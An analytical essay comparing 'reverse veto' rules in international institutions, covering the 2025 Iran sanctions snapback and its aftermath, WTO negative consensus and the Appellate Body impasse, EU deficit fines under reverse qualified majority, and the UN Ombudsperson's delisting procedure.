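In a joint letter on 2 September, China, Iran and Russia called the European notice "null and void". They said that the three European governments had not exhausted the dispute procedure, and had lost their standing by siding with the United States after it left the agreement and by keeping some of their own sanctions on Iran. Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." On this view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, and the Council's authority to consider Iran's nuclear programme ended with it.

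The British representative replied that the resolution required only that a participant state give notice of what it believed to be significant non-performance. France added that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019. The Europeans held that the old resolutions were already back in force by the October date, so only the parts of Resolution 2231 that had suspended the sanctions ended then.

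Much of this repeated the arguments of 2020. Britain now relied on the bare wording of the resolution, as the State Department had then. Russia and China objected to the complainants' own bad conduct and to the unfinished dispute procedure, as Pickering and Luers had in the American case. The Europeans had a better case than the Americans, since they never left the agreement and had at least begun the dispute procedure. Russia could fairly say that they never completed it, but the Council had not made that a condition, and Iran's breach of the limits was not seriously in doubt.

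Whether Resolution 2231 expired in October depends on whether the European notice was valid, because under the resolution a successful snapback cancelled the end date. If the notice was valid, the old sanctions had returned three weeks before the resolution could expire; otherwise, they never returned.

As in 2020, nobody had the authority to settle this, but the UN's officials responded differently. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the Secretariat considers the sanctions to have applied again from 27 September 2025. It put the sanctions committee's website and list of names back online. Russia's delegate called the position of the Secretariat's leadership "erroneous and unlawful". Guterres had refused to act in 2020, when thirteen Council members rejected the notice, whereas in 2025 only four voted to keep the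 sanctions lifted.

### A committee without a chair

On the day of the second vote, Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether the Americans and Europeans could re-create a panel of experts to deal with enforcement.

The sanctions of 2006 to 2010 had depended on two bodies. The 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it, consisted of all fifteen Council members. It approved exemptions, kept the list of sanctioned people and companies, and reported to the Council every 90 days. An independent panel of experts investigated violations. Sievers and Daws noticed in early 2020 that Resolution 2231 did not explicitly provide for either body after a snapback. They presumed that both would return, because the old provisions were to apply "in the same manner" as before.

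The old voting rules returned along with the old provisions. Any member of the committee could block the appointment of experts, and the panel's mandate would expire unless the Council renewed it. Before the vote in September 2025, Security Council Report noted suggestions that Russia and China might obstruct the committee, the panel and the choice of a chair. They obstructed all three during the following year.

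The committee held no meetings between 27 September 2025 and 8 June 2026, according to a draft report that Security Council Report describes. It had no chair, and Russia and China did not accept that it existed. The dispute kept the Council from agreeing on who would chair its subsidiary bodies that year. The committee received 13 requests to release frozen assets and objected to none. Each time, Russia and China wrote to say that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. The United States proposed an update to the list of names, and a senior UN official proposed eight people for the expert panel. The committee approved neither proposal, apparently because Russia and China opposed both.

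Russia and China also blocked the sanctions committee's reports. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, took on the functions of the committee's missing chair and drafted a report on its work. Russia and China objected to the report and to the Council's programme for the month, which included a briefing on it. According to Security Council Report, the United States issued an informal plan instead and held the meeting anyway. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda, which is a procedural matter and can't be vetoed, and the United States won by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. In June, under Colombia's presidency, the same thing happened with the same result. The Council could therefore hold a meeting about its sanctions committee but could not receive a report from it. Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report in the committee's place until the members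 settled their differences.

### The veto of 17 September 2026

The committee has no end date, but the panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. In March, Russia and China had said jointly that the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish" either body, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reported. The five permanent members argued over the snapback again in the second week of September, according to Middle East Monitor's *Permanent 5 members clash in UN Security Council over Iran sanctions snapback* (2026). The United States then asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year.

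The meeting of 17 September began with another dispute about the agenda. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia called the agenda item "non-existent". France replied that the snapback had restored the resolution governing the panel, that the Secretary-General had acknowledged this, and that the Council therefore had to decide on renewal. Eleven members voted for the American draft and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, though they held that the snapback had never restored the mandate it would renew. A 2022 General Assembly resolution calls for the Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto.

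| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2020 | Extend the arms embargo | 2 | 2 | 11 | Failed |
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so the sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 for six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| 12 March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed, with no veto available |
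| 9 June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed, with no veto available |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |

The immediate loss was small, because the panel had never had any members. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) explains that the Council could not reach the consensus needed to appoint them. But while the mandate existed, Western governments could hope to fill the seats eventually. After the vote, the American delegation said it would give up on the panel and focus on finding the committee a chair and updating the list of names. That seems optimistic, because Russia and China had been blocking both.

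Western governments may end up doing the monitoring themselves. The Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) mentions a possible team that would include France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments set up a similar arrangement for North Korea after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring there in 2024. Such a team could work without the Council's permission, but it would lack the Council's authority, and Russia and China would presumably dismiss its findings as the work of Iran's opponents.

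### Russian and Chinese compliance

Russia and China openly reject the sanctions, but there is little public evidence of what they have sold to Iran or bought from it. The most specific claims come from the United States. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that an American ambassador accused Russia of repeatedly acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. These transfers would breach the restored resolutions if they took place after the snapback took effect. The date given for the helicopters meets that condition, but VOA gives no dates for the missile transfers, so some or all of them may have happened earlier. The ambassador made only a general accusation of noncompliance against China.

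The United States was at war with Iran for most of 2026 and had every reason to publicise violations, so its word is not enough to establish that they occurred. Russia and China deny that the sanctions exist, but this does not show whether goods have moved. The expert panel was meant to investigate such questions. Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, said after the veto that the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners. She may well be right, but her claim is hard to confirm without the panel.

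Compliance by Russia and China may matter less for Iran's economy than for its armed forces. Kelsey Davenport told Just Security in 2025 that the return of UN sanctions would have little economic effect, because American sanctions had already ended nearly all the business that the nuclear agreement allowed. But the arms and missile bans would make transactions such as Iran's supply of drones to Russia illegal. Davenport warned that Russia and China might not enforce the restored measures, and that other states might ignore them too, since many would think it unjust to punish Iran after Israel and the United States had bombed it. The Council has few ways to make states carry out its decisions.

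### Whether the snapback achieved its purpose

In 2015 the American ambassador said the snapback was meant to restore sanctions without Russian and Chinese support. By that standard it worked. In the view of the Secretariat and most of the Council, six resolutions were legally back in force a month after the European notice, despite Russian and Chinese objections. Without the snapback, the Council would have ended its consideration of Iran's nuclear program on 18 October 2025. Davenport thought the Council was unlikely to apply new pressure after that unless Iran moved openly toward a bomb.

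The snapback has a poor record on its larger aim, which was to hold Iran to the limits in the agreement. Iran started to exceed them in 2019, while three European governments could have restored the sanctions at any time. The threat did not deter Iran, partly because American sanctions had already taken away most of the economic benefit it stood to lose, and partly because the Europeans plainly did not want to use the snapback, which would end an agreement they were trying to save. Iran did care about the UN measures, though not enough to accept the European terms in September 2025. It wanted the Council to close its file and treat it as an ordinary member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it threatened to leave that treaty if the sanctions came back.

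The sanctions did not bring the inspectors back either. Iran had shut them out in the summer of 2025, before the European notice, so the snapback did not cause the loss of access. The thirty-day deadline probably helped produce the Cairo agreement, but a year later the agency still could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Locating this material had been one of the Europeans' main aims.

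On 28 February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned, Israel and the United States attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. American diplomats told the Council that day that Iran's nuclear programme was a threat to international peace. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, but by September the Associated Press still described the war as a stalemate. In 2025 Davenport's worst case had included renewed conflict and an Iranian withdrawal from the treaty. She argued that pressure works best when the other side has a believable way out, and doubted that Iran saw the United States as a credible negotiating partner. Blaming the snapback for the war would go too far, because the bombing in June 2025 came before the sanctions returned, and the United States and Iran were still holding talks when the February attack began. But restoring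 the sanctions did not remove the danger that the United States gave as a reason for fighting.

Enforcing the sanctions has been difficult partly because the negotiators in 2015 made the sanctions return by default but left the bodies that would supervise them under the ordinary rules. Gowan and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that UN sanctions can have legal force without a panel to monitor them, which is now the case for Iran's. The negotiators could have made the panel return too, for as long as the sanctions lasted, with the Secretary-General's nominees taking their seats unless the Council voted against them. Russia and China might not have accepted this in 2015.

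Russia and China can now keep the committee from working, while France, the United Kingdom or the United States can veto any resolution to lift the sanctions, which no longer have an end date. The sanctions were part of the talks in April 2026, when American and Iranian negotiators tried to turn their ceasefire into a lasting peace. If the two governments ever agree to lift them, the Council will need to pass a resolution, and Russia and China, which say the sanctions do not exist, will have to decide how to vote.

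## Trade rulings and budget fines that stand unless voted down

Diplomats designed the Iran snapback for one country, and it has taken effect once, but two economic organisations use reverse vetoes as part of their ordinary rules. Since 1995, rulings in trade disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, have stood unless every member agrees to reject them. Since 2011, a proposed European Union fine on a government that borrows too much has stood unless a large majority of the other governments rejects it within ten days. Governments have never voted down a trade ruling or a deficit fine, but they have found other ways to avoid the penalties.

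### Negative consensus at the WTO

The WTO took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that governed most world trade from 1948. Under GATT, a panel of experts could find that a government had broken the rules, but its report had no legal force until the member governments accepted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021), a study for the US Congress, notes that a single country could also prevent a panel from forming. Van den Bossche (2021), a former chair of the WTO's appeals tribunal, writes in *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body* that losing governments blocked more and more reports from the early 1980s onward.

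At the WTO, a decision passes by consensus if no member at the meeting formally objects. In 1995 the members switched to negative consensus for setting up a panel, adopting a ruling and authorising retaliation. Under negative consensus, a decision passes unless there is a consensus to reject it.

Suppose the European Union wins a WTO case against India, and every other government thinks the panel misread the treaty. They can reject the ruling only by consensus, so the EU can protect it by objecting. Any WTO member that wins a case can do the same, whatever its size, whereas in the Security Council only a permanent member could have protected the snapback with a single vote.

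The winner of a WTO dispute also has less power because it must first persuade a panel that it is right. Under Resolution 2231, each government judged for itself whether a complaint against Iran was valid. WTO panelists represent neither side, which makes it easier to defend a rule that lets one state prevail over all the others.

### From complaint to retaliation

A WTO treaty, the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, sets a time limit for nearly every stage of the procedure.

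| Stage | Time limit | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between the two sides | The complainant can ask for a panel after 60 days | A settlement |
| Setting up a panel | The second meeting at which the request is on the agenda | Consensus against |
| Panel's work | Six months as a rule, nine at most | The complainant suspends or drops the case |
| Adopting the panel's report | 60 days after it comes out | Consensus against, or an appeal |
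| Appeal | 60 days as a rule, 90 at most | The appealing side withdraws |
| Adopting the appeal report | 30 days after it comes out | Consensus against |
| Time to comply | Usually no more than 15 months | Compliance ends the dispute |
| Authorising retaliation | 30 days after the time to comply runs out | Consensus against |

The accused government can block a request for a panel once. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on extra American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods, and the United States objected, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports. If Brazil puts its request on the agenda again, the members will set up the panel unless all of them, including Brazil, decide against it.

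Retaliation usually means the winner raises tariffs on the loser's exports. If the loser objects to the proposed amount, arbitrators decide how much is fair, and the winner then gets authorisation by negative consensus. The WTO collects no fine and sends no inspectors, so the automatic vote gives the winner only a legal right to impose a penalty itself. A small country may gain little from raising tariffs on a large country's exports.

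Even so, the system had a good record. Van den Bossche counts 235 panel reports and 148 appeal reports that the members had adopted by October 2021. He estimates that governments complied in more than 80% of the disputes in which they had to withdraw or change a measure. Those figures don't prove that negative consensus caused the compliance, since governments also care about their reputations and expect to bring cases of their own. But under the old rule, many of those governments could have kept the ruling from becoming binding.

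### Why the United States wanted the change

In the early 1980s, the United States won a series of GATT cases about European farm policy, including cases on pasta, canned fruit and citrus, but the European Community blocked the reports' adoption. American exporters and members of Congress concluded that winning at GATT was often worthless. In its 1988 trade act, Congress made faster and more effective dispute settlement one of its main aims for the trade talks then under way.

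Other governments also worried about Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States investigate foreign trade practices and impose tariffs in response without waiting for an international ruling. Van den Bossche writes that governments negotiated the new system to address the United States' use of this power, which had grown since the early 1980s. Automatic adoption suited both the other governments, which wanted the United States to take its complaints to a common tribunal, and the United States, which wanted rulings that the loser could not block.

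The United States had to give up its own power to block rulings, which it too had used, for instance against a 1994 ruling on its embargo on tuna from countries whose fishing methods killed dolphins. American negotiators presumably expected to gain more as a complainant than they would lose as a defendant. By July 2021, the United States had filed 124 disputes and other members had filed 156 against it, according to Hart and Murrill.

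Governments that were about to lose their veto over rulings also wanted protection against bad rulings, so the negotiators created the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven judges who could correct a panel's legal errors. Under GATT, the losing government had decided for itself whether a report was too flawed to accept. The new system gave that decision to judges and depended on having enough of them.

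### How one member disabled the appeals stage

Judges on the Appellate Body serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them hear each appeal. The treaty requires member governments to fill vacancies as they arise, but they make appointments by ordinary consensus. One government can therefore keep a seat empty by objecting, and there is no automatic procedure for filling it.

For years this caused little trouble because governments used such objections with restraint. Van den Bossche, in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, explains that members were expected to block decisions only when a vital national interest was at stake. The Obama administration began using this power against individual judges. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American. It opposed a Kenyan nominee in 2014 and blocked the reappointment of a South Korean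 judge in 2016, complaining of "abstract discussions" in his opinions. The members later filled the seats. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment, which left the Appellate Body with one judge on 11 December 2019, two short of a quorum. That judge's term ended in November 2020.

This also lets a losing government block a panel report. Under Article 16.4 of the treaty, members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so the government can file an appeal that nobody will ever hear. WTO diplomats call this appealing "into the void". The rule that a ruling stands unless everyone rejects it is still in force, but an appealed ruling never reaches the vote. The Iran sanctions had a similar problem when Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the expert panel meant to monitor them.

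The United States objected that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let judges finish cases after their terms had ended, treated its own past rulings as binding precedent and, above all, created obligations that governments had never accepted. Several of those obligations limited the tariffs that the United States puts on imports it considers subsidised or unfairly cheap. American officials sometimes raised these objections even after winning a case. In 2011 they complained that a ruling upholding American tariffs on Chinese tyres was late.

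The deadline complaint also threatened negative consensus. In a dispute between Russia and Ukraine in September 2019, the United States argued that a report issued after 90 days was not an Appellate Body report under the treaty, so the rule for adopting such reports automatically did not apply to it. If other members had accepted this, late rulings would have needed ordinary consensus, and the losing side could once again have blocked them.

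Hart and Murrill say the judges arguably exceeded their mandate by missing the deadline, but note that the judges blamed complex cases and a shortage of staff. Most members rejected the broader charge of overreach. In October 2019 they negotiated a compromise that addressed the American complaints and kept the Appellate Body's main features, but the United States rejected it as insufficient. Van den Bossche, who served on the tribunal until that year, says the United States had offered no specific proposals of its own. He is not a neutral witness, but the United States blocked appointments both before and after the compromise, which fits his account.

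The strongest part of the American case is that governments lost any practical way to overturn a ruling they thought was wrong. Under GATT, a government could block the individual report. After 1995 it could not, and members could hardly ever correct the judges by changing the rules, because new rules required consensus and the winner of the dispute would object. Automatic adoption may therefore have given the judges more power than the negotiators intended. This does not justify shutting down every appeal, but it helps explain why the United States, having lost its veto over rulings, blocked the appointment of new judges instead.

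The negotiators could have protected the tribunal by making appointments automatic too. For instance, a selection committee's nominee could have taken the seat unless the members agreed by consensus to reject the nomination. Alternatively, an appeal not heard within 90 days could have lapsed, leaving the panel's report in force. This would have removed the incentive to appeal to an empty tribunal, but it would have left some flawed panel reports uncorrected.

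### Rulings in the void

The WTO reported appeals pending in 25 disputes at the end of 2022. An encyclopedia article, *Appellate Body*, cites a WTO count of 32 panel rulings appealed by April 2025 to a tribunal that could not hear them, two in cases that the United States had brought and 11 in cases against it. At least one more appeal followed, after a panel found on 30 January 2026 that American tax credits favouring domestic content in clean energy projects broke WTO rules. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed that ruling to the tribunal it had emptied.

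Naidu (2026) argues in *Into the Void* that the case shows that a government can demand stricter subsidy rules for others while keeping its own prohibited subsidies "without meaningful consequence". The appeal does have that effect, but other governments have used appeals in the same way. In 2022 Indonesia appealed a ruling about its restrictions on raw materials exports. *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, complains that Indonesia had turned down repeated offers to have arbitrators hear the appeal instead.

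Governments that lose a dispute don't always appeal. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, examined disputes from 2020 to 2022 and found some in which governments gave up the chance to appeal and others that went to arbitration. A government may want to settle, or may want the other side to obey the next ruling. The two sides can also postpone adoption while they negotiate. In November 2026, China and Türkiye obtained more time to discuss a ruling on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles. In an earlier postponement, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the members agreed that negative consensus would still apply if either side later asked them to adopt the report, unless one side appealed first. Even the United States was willing to support this arrangement.

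The loser's ability to cancel a ruling with a letter has probably discouraged complaints, because it gives governments less reason to spend years on a case. Members filed 39 new disputes in 2018, 5 in 2020 and 8 in the first nine months of 2021. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. The missing judges can't explain the whole fall, since 2018 was unusually busy, partly because of new American tariffs.

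### The substitute tribunal

In 2020 the EU, China and other WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The WTO treaty already let two governments send a dispute to arbitration if they both agreed, and MPIA members agree in advance to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, hear each case. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) describes the arrangement as a way to preserve the dispute system after the blockage.

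An arbitration award needs no vote, because the two sides have promised to treat it as final. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask the WTO for permission to retaliate, and negative consensus applies to that request as usual. Arbitration therefore avoids the problem of blocked appointments but keeps the automatic penalty.

The arrangement has produced few awards. The second, in July 2025, went against China, which had joined the arrangement. The case concerned Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) reports that the panel had found for China but the arbitrators reversed that finding in favour of the EU.

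The MPIA, a WTO arbitration scheme, had 62 members covering 60.4% of world trade in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026), which counts the EU and its 27 member states separately. In March, before Cambodia joined, Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) listed 34 participants, counting the EU as one. Japan, Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom are also members.

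The United States and India do not belong to the MPIA. American officials say that it repeats the Appellate Body's faults. India fears that governments with a tribunal that suits them will stop pressing the United States to restore the Appellate Body. Sixty-two members do now have a substitute in the MPIA, but nearly all of them still ask for the Appellate Body's return. The MPIA cannot help in a dispute with the United States or India, because both sides have to belong to it.

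On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again, citing 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. Members were holding information sessions on reform that autumn, but Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), which two trade specialists maintain, recorded no progress on dispute settlement between December 2024 and September 2026. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years, and warn that many of the reforms under discussion would weaken appeals rather than restore them.

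### France and Germany in 2003

The European Union's problem was that finance ministers had to vote to penalize one another's governments. Countries that share the euro can harm each other by borrowing recklessly, so EU treaties limit governments' annual deficits to 3% of national income and their debts to 60%. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors both. If a deficit is excessive, the Commission can recommend steps that lead from a warning to a fine, and the finance ministers decide on each one.

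France and Germany exceeded the deficit limit in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to give the two governments formal notice to cut their deficits, the last step before possible fines. Only the euro countries could vote, and neither France nor Germany could vote on its own case. The measure needed two thirds of the weighted votes.

In the German case, the other eleven euro governments had 60 votes, and the proposal needed 40 to pass. France and Italy had ten each, so together with any third government they could defeat it. France could vote on Germany's case and Germany on France's, which gave each a reason to be lenient. The Commission's recommendations failed in both cases. The ministers then adopted their own text, which put the proceedings on hold, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain.

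The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the ministers' text because they could not replace the treaty's procedure with their own. But the court refused to review their failure to adopt the Commission's recommendations, because the ministers had no duty to produce a majority, and without one there was no decision to annul. Under an ordinary voting rule, a government could escape a penalty because its colleagues failed to agree.

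The case remained the standard example of why the budget rules did not work, but the voting rules did not change until the debt crisis that began in Greece in late 2009. In September 2010 the Commission proposed that its recommendations for sanctions should stand unless the ministers voted them down. In Deauville the next month, the French and German leaders agreed to soften the plan. The European Parliament pressed for the stronger version, and much of it survived in the laws that took effect in December 2011.

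### The reverse majority in numbers

The 2011 rule covers fines on euro countries. If the ministers find that a government has taken no effective action to correct an excessive deficit, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of the country's annual output. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the ministers rejects it within ten days. The same majority can also change the amount. The country facing the fine has no vote.

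A qualified majority requires at least 55% of the governments that can vote, and they must represent at least 65% of the people in all the countries that can vote. Twenty-one countries have used the euro since Bulgaria joined in January 2026. If the Commission recommends a fine on Spain, the other twenty governments can vote. To reject the fine, at least eleven of them must vote against it, and those governments must represent at least about 201 million of the twenty countries' roughly 309 million people.

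| | Ordinary qualified majority | Reverse qualified majority |
|---|---|---|
| What the vote decides | Whether to impose the fine on Spain | Whether to stop the fine on Spain |
| Votes needed | 11 of 20 governments, with 65% of the population | 11 of 20 governments, with 65% of the population |
| Who could defeat the vote | France, Italy and any third government | Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland |
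| Result if the vote fails | No fine | The fine stands |

Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland have about 116 million people, or 38% of the total. Under the reverse rule, they could keep the fine in force even if the other sixteen governments voted to stop it. Under the ordinary rule, France and Italy could protect Spain from the fine with the help of one other country, as they could have protected Germany in 2003. An abstention makes the vote harder to win under either rule, so under the reverse rule, ministers who abstain to avoid taking sides help keep the fine in force.

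No single country can insist on a fine, unlike under negative consensus, where the winner can prevail against everyone else. Before the Commission can recommend a fine, the ministers must also find by ordinary qualified majority that the government took no effective action. The treaty requires that vote, so the 2011 laws could not remove it. In a separate 2012 agreement, the euro governments promised to support the Commission in such cases unless a qualified majority of them opposed it, but the finding still requires a vote.

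### Spain and Portugal in 2016

Spain and Portugal were the first countries to face a possible fine under the new rule. Portugal was supposed to bring its deficit below 3% of GDP by 2015, but it was 4.4% that year. Spain's was 5.1%, against a target of 4.2%. On 12 July 2016 the ministers voted to find that neither government had taken effective action. The same vote, or a very similar one, had failed in 2003.

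The Commission then had to recommend a fine. At 0.2% of output, Spain would have owed about 2.2 billion euros and Portugal about 360 million. Both governments asked for leniency, which the 2011 law allows. On 27 July the Commission recommended a fine of zero for both, citing the difficult economic conditions and both countries' reforms. It also gave them new deadlines. The ministers agreed in August.

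The reverse vote could have got a large fine past reluctant ministers, but only if the Commission had proposed one. Portugal brought its deficit below 3% in 2016 and Spain did so in 2018, so it is hard to argue that fines were needed to reduce the deficits, though they might have made other governments take the rules more seriously.

### Whether the pressure moved to the Commission

One explanation is that the reversal moved the political pressure from the ministers' vote to the Commission's proposal. Before 2011 the Commission could recommend harsh measures at little political risk, because the ministers would probably soften them and take the blame. After 2011 its recommendation would almost certainly stand, so the Commission would be responsible for fining an elected government, and anyone who wanted to prevent the fine would do best to lobby the commissioners.

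The change in the Commission's behaviour fits this account. In 2003 it confronted the two largest euro countries and then took the ministers to court. In 2015 it gave France two more years to meet the deficit limit, after earlier extensions. When asked the following year why France had been treated this way, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, answered, "because it is France". According to press reports, the German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, phoned commissioners before the decision on Spain and Portugal to argue against fines. Schäuble was known for defending strict budgets, but Spain's prime minister was a political ally who was trying to form a government.

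Schäuble's calls also weaken the explanation. If Germany did not want Spain fined, the Commission's caution may not have blocked a fine that a majority wanted. A proposed fine might even have been the first to be rejected in a reverse vote. The Commission may have shared the governments' view that it made little sense to take two billion euros from a country because it was short of money. Europe was also recovering from a long recession in 2016, and Juncker had promised a more political Commission. Any of these could have led to a lenient decision under the old voting rule too.

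The Commission held firm with Italy. In October 2018 it rejected the Italian government's draft budget, and the next month it took a first step toward proceedings over Italy's debt. In December the government cut its planned deficit for 2019 from 2.4% to 2.04% of output, and the Commission dropped the matter. Investors had been demanding higher interest on Italian bonds, which probably worried the government more than a distant fine. But the Commission was plainly willing to use the procedure against a large country, at least while it could still bargain.

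The reversal probably shifted some of the pressure, but the evidence is one decision on fines and a few on deadlines. It is safer to say that the 2011 rule removed one obstacle, the need to assemble a majority for the fine, and left two others. Someone still had to propose the fine, and governments had to want the rules enforced. Getting someone to start a case is less difficult at the WTO, because complaints come from governments whose exporters are losing money, which gives them a reason to persist. The Commission gains nothing from a fine except respect for the rules, and it needs member governments' cooperation on everything else.

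The EU revised its budget rules in April 2024 but did not change who proposes fines. Governments now agree on spending paths that last several years. Fines at the treaty's last stage are smaller, at up to 0.05% of output every six months, partly in the hope that the Commission and the ministers will find them easier to use. These fines still need an ordinary majority. The 2011 law and its reverse vote stayed in force. In July 2024 the ministers opened deficit proceedings against seven countries, including France and Italy. A year later they found that Romania had taken no effective action on its deficit, but Romania cannot be fined because it does not use the euro. By the end of 2025, no government had paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

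Two governments have paid fines under the 2011 law for another offence, misreporting their figures. Spain had to pay about 19 million euros in 2015 because the region of Valencia had concealed health spending, and Austria about 27 million in 2018 over the province of Salzburg's accounts. The reverse vote does not apply to these fines, so ministers had to approve them by ordinary qualified majority, and did both times. The sums were small, the facts came from an investigation, and nobody could argue that the fines would punish a country for being in recession.

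## Terrorism delistings and International Criminal Court deferrals

Trade rulings and budget fines penalise governments, but the Security Council also penalises individuals by putting them on sanctions lists. Since 2011, one of those lists has used a reverse veto for removals. If an independent official recommends removing a name, it comes off unless every member of the Council wants to keep it. A similar rule applies to the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. Its cases go ahead unless the Council votes to suspend them.

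Neither arrangement required a change to the UN Charter. The Security Council created the delisting procedure by its own resolution, and the states that founded the International Criminal Court wrote the deferral rule into the Court's treaty.

### A list with no way off

The Council first sanctioned an individual in April 2000, when it listed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. After the attacks of September 2001, its committee on Al-Qaida and the Taliban added many more names. Governments had to freeze these people's assets and refuse them entry. A senior UN official later admitted that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset" (Biersteker and van den Herik 2026, *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*).

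At first, people on the list had no way to ask for removal. From 2002 they could ask their own government to raise the matter with the government that had proposed listing them. From 2006 they could write to a UN office, the Focal Point, which forwarded their requests to the committee. But the committee decided by consensus, so any one of its fifteen members, elected or permanent, could veto a removal and keep the name on the list indefinitely.

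The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001. The European Union carries out UN sanctions through its own laws, and Kadi sued to overturn the law that froze his assets. A lower EU court dismissed his case in 2005 because the Charter obliges states to carry out the Council's decisions and puts that duty above their other treaties. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled for Kadi. It held that it could review the European law, though not the Council decision behind it, and found that the EU had frozen his property without showing him the evidence or giving him a proper chance to reply. The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again, and he won a second lawsuit.

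Governments feared that European states would stop applying UN sanctions if their own courts ordered them to, and that other countries would then feel free to do the same. In December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson to examine removal requests from people on the Al-Qaida list. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, proposed changes to the procedure before the office came up for renewal in 2011, and the Council then reversed the default. Kadi left the UN list in 2012 on the Ombudsperson's recommendation.

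### How a name comes off

A person who wants to leave the list applies directly to the Ombudsperson, who spends four to six months collecting information from governments and another two to four months talking with the applicant. The test is whether there is still a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), the Ombudsperson judges only the evidence available now and does not review the original decision. That probably makes a recommendation easier for governments to accept, since nobody has to admit the listing was a mistake.

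If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it normally stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end sixty days after the committee has considered the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. A single member who favours removal is therefore enough to have the name removed. Galbraith's study inaccurately summarises the rule as removal "in the absence of objection", which would be a silence procedure.

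The case of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman, shows how long this takes. His petition reached the committee on 28 December 2023, and the Ombudsperson submitted a report ten months later. The Ombudsperson presented it to the committee on 23 December 2024, and the committee removed Dumont from the list sixty days later, on 21 February 2025. Refusals are quicker, and in three cases in 2024 and 2025 the committee decided on the day of the presentation to keep the name on the list.

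A member that opposes a removal can also have the case referred to the full Council, which is supposed to decide within another sixty days. The sanctions stay in force in the meantime. The 2011 resolution does not make clear what happens if the Council fails to agree. If the sanctions continue until the Council decides, a permanent member could have a case referred and then veto the removal, which would restore the blocking power that the committee rule took away.

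### The record so far

By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 petitions after a full review, granting 72 (69%) and refusing 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The successful petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. The committee removed at least one more name that June, that of Hajjaj al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti, according to Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

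The committee has never used its power to reject a recommendation for removal, and the Council has never overturned one. Some governments may still have found some recommendations unconvincing, because an override needs all fifteen votes and a single member can block it.

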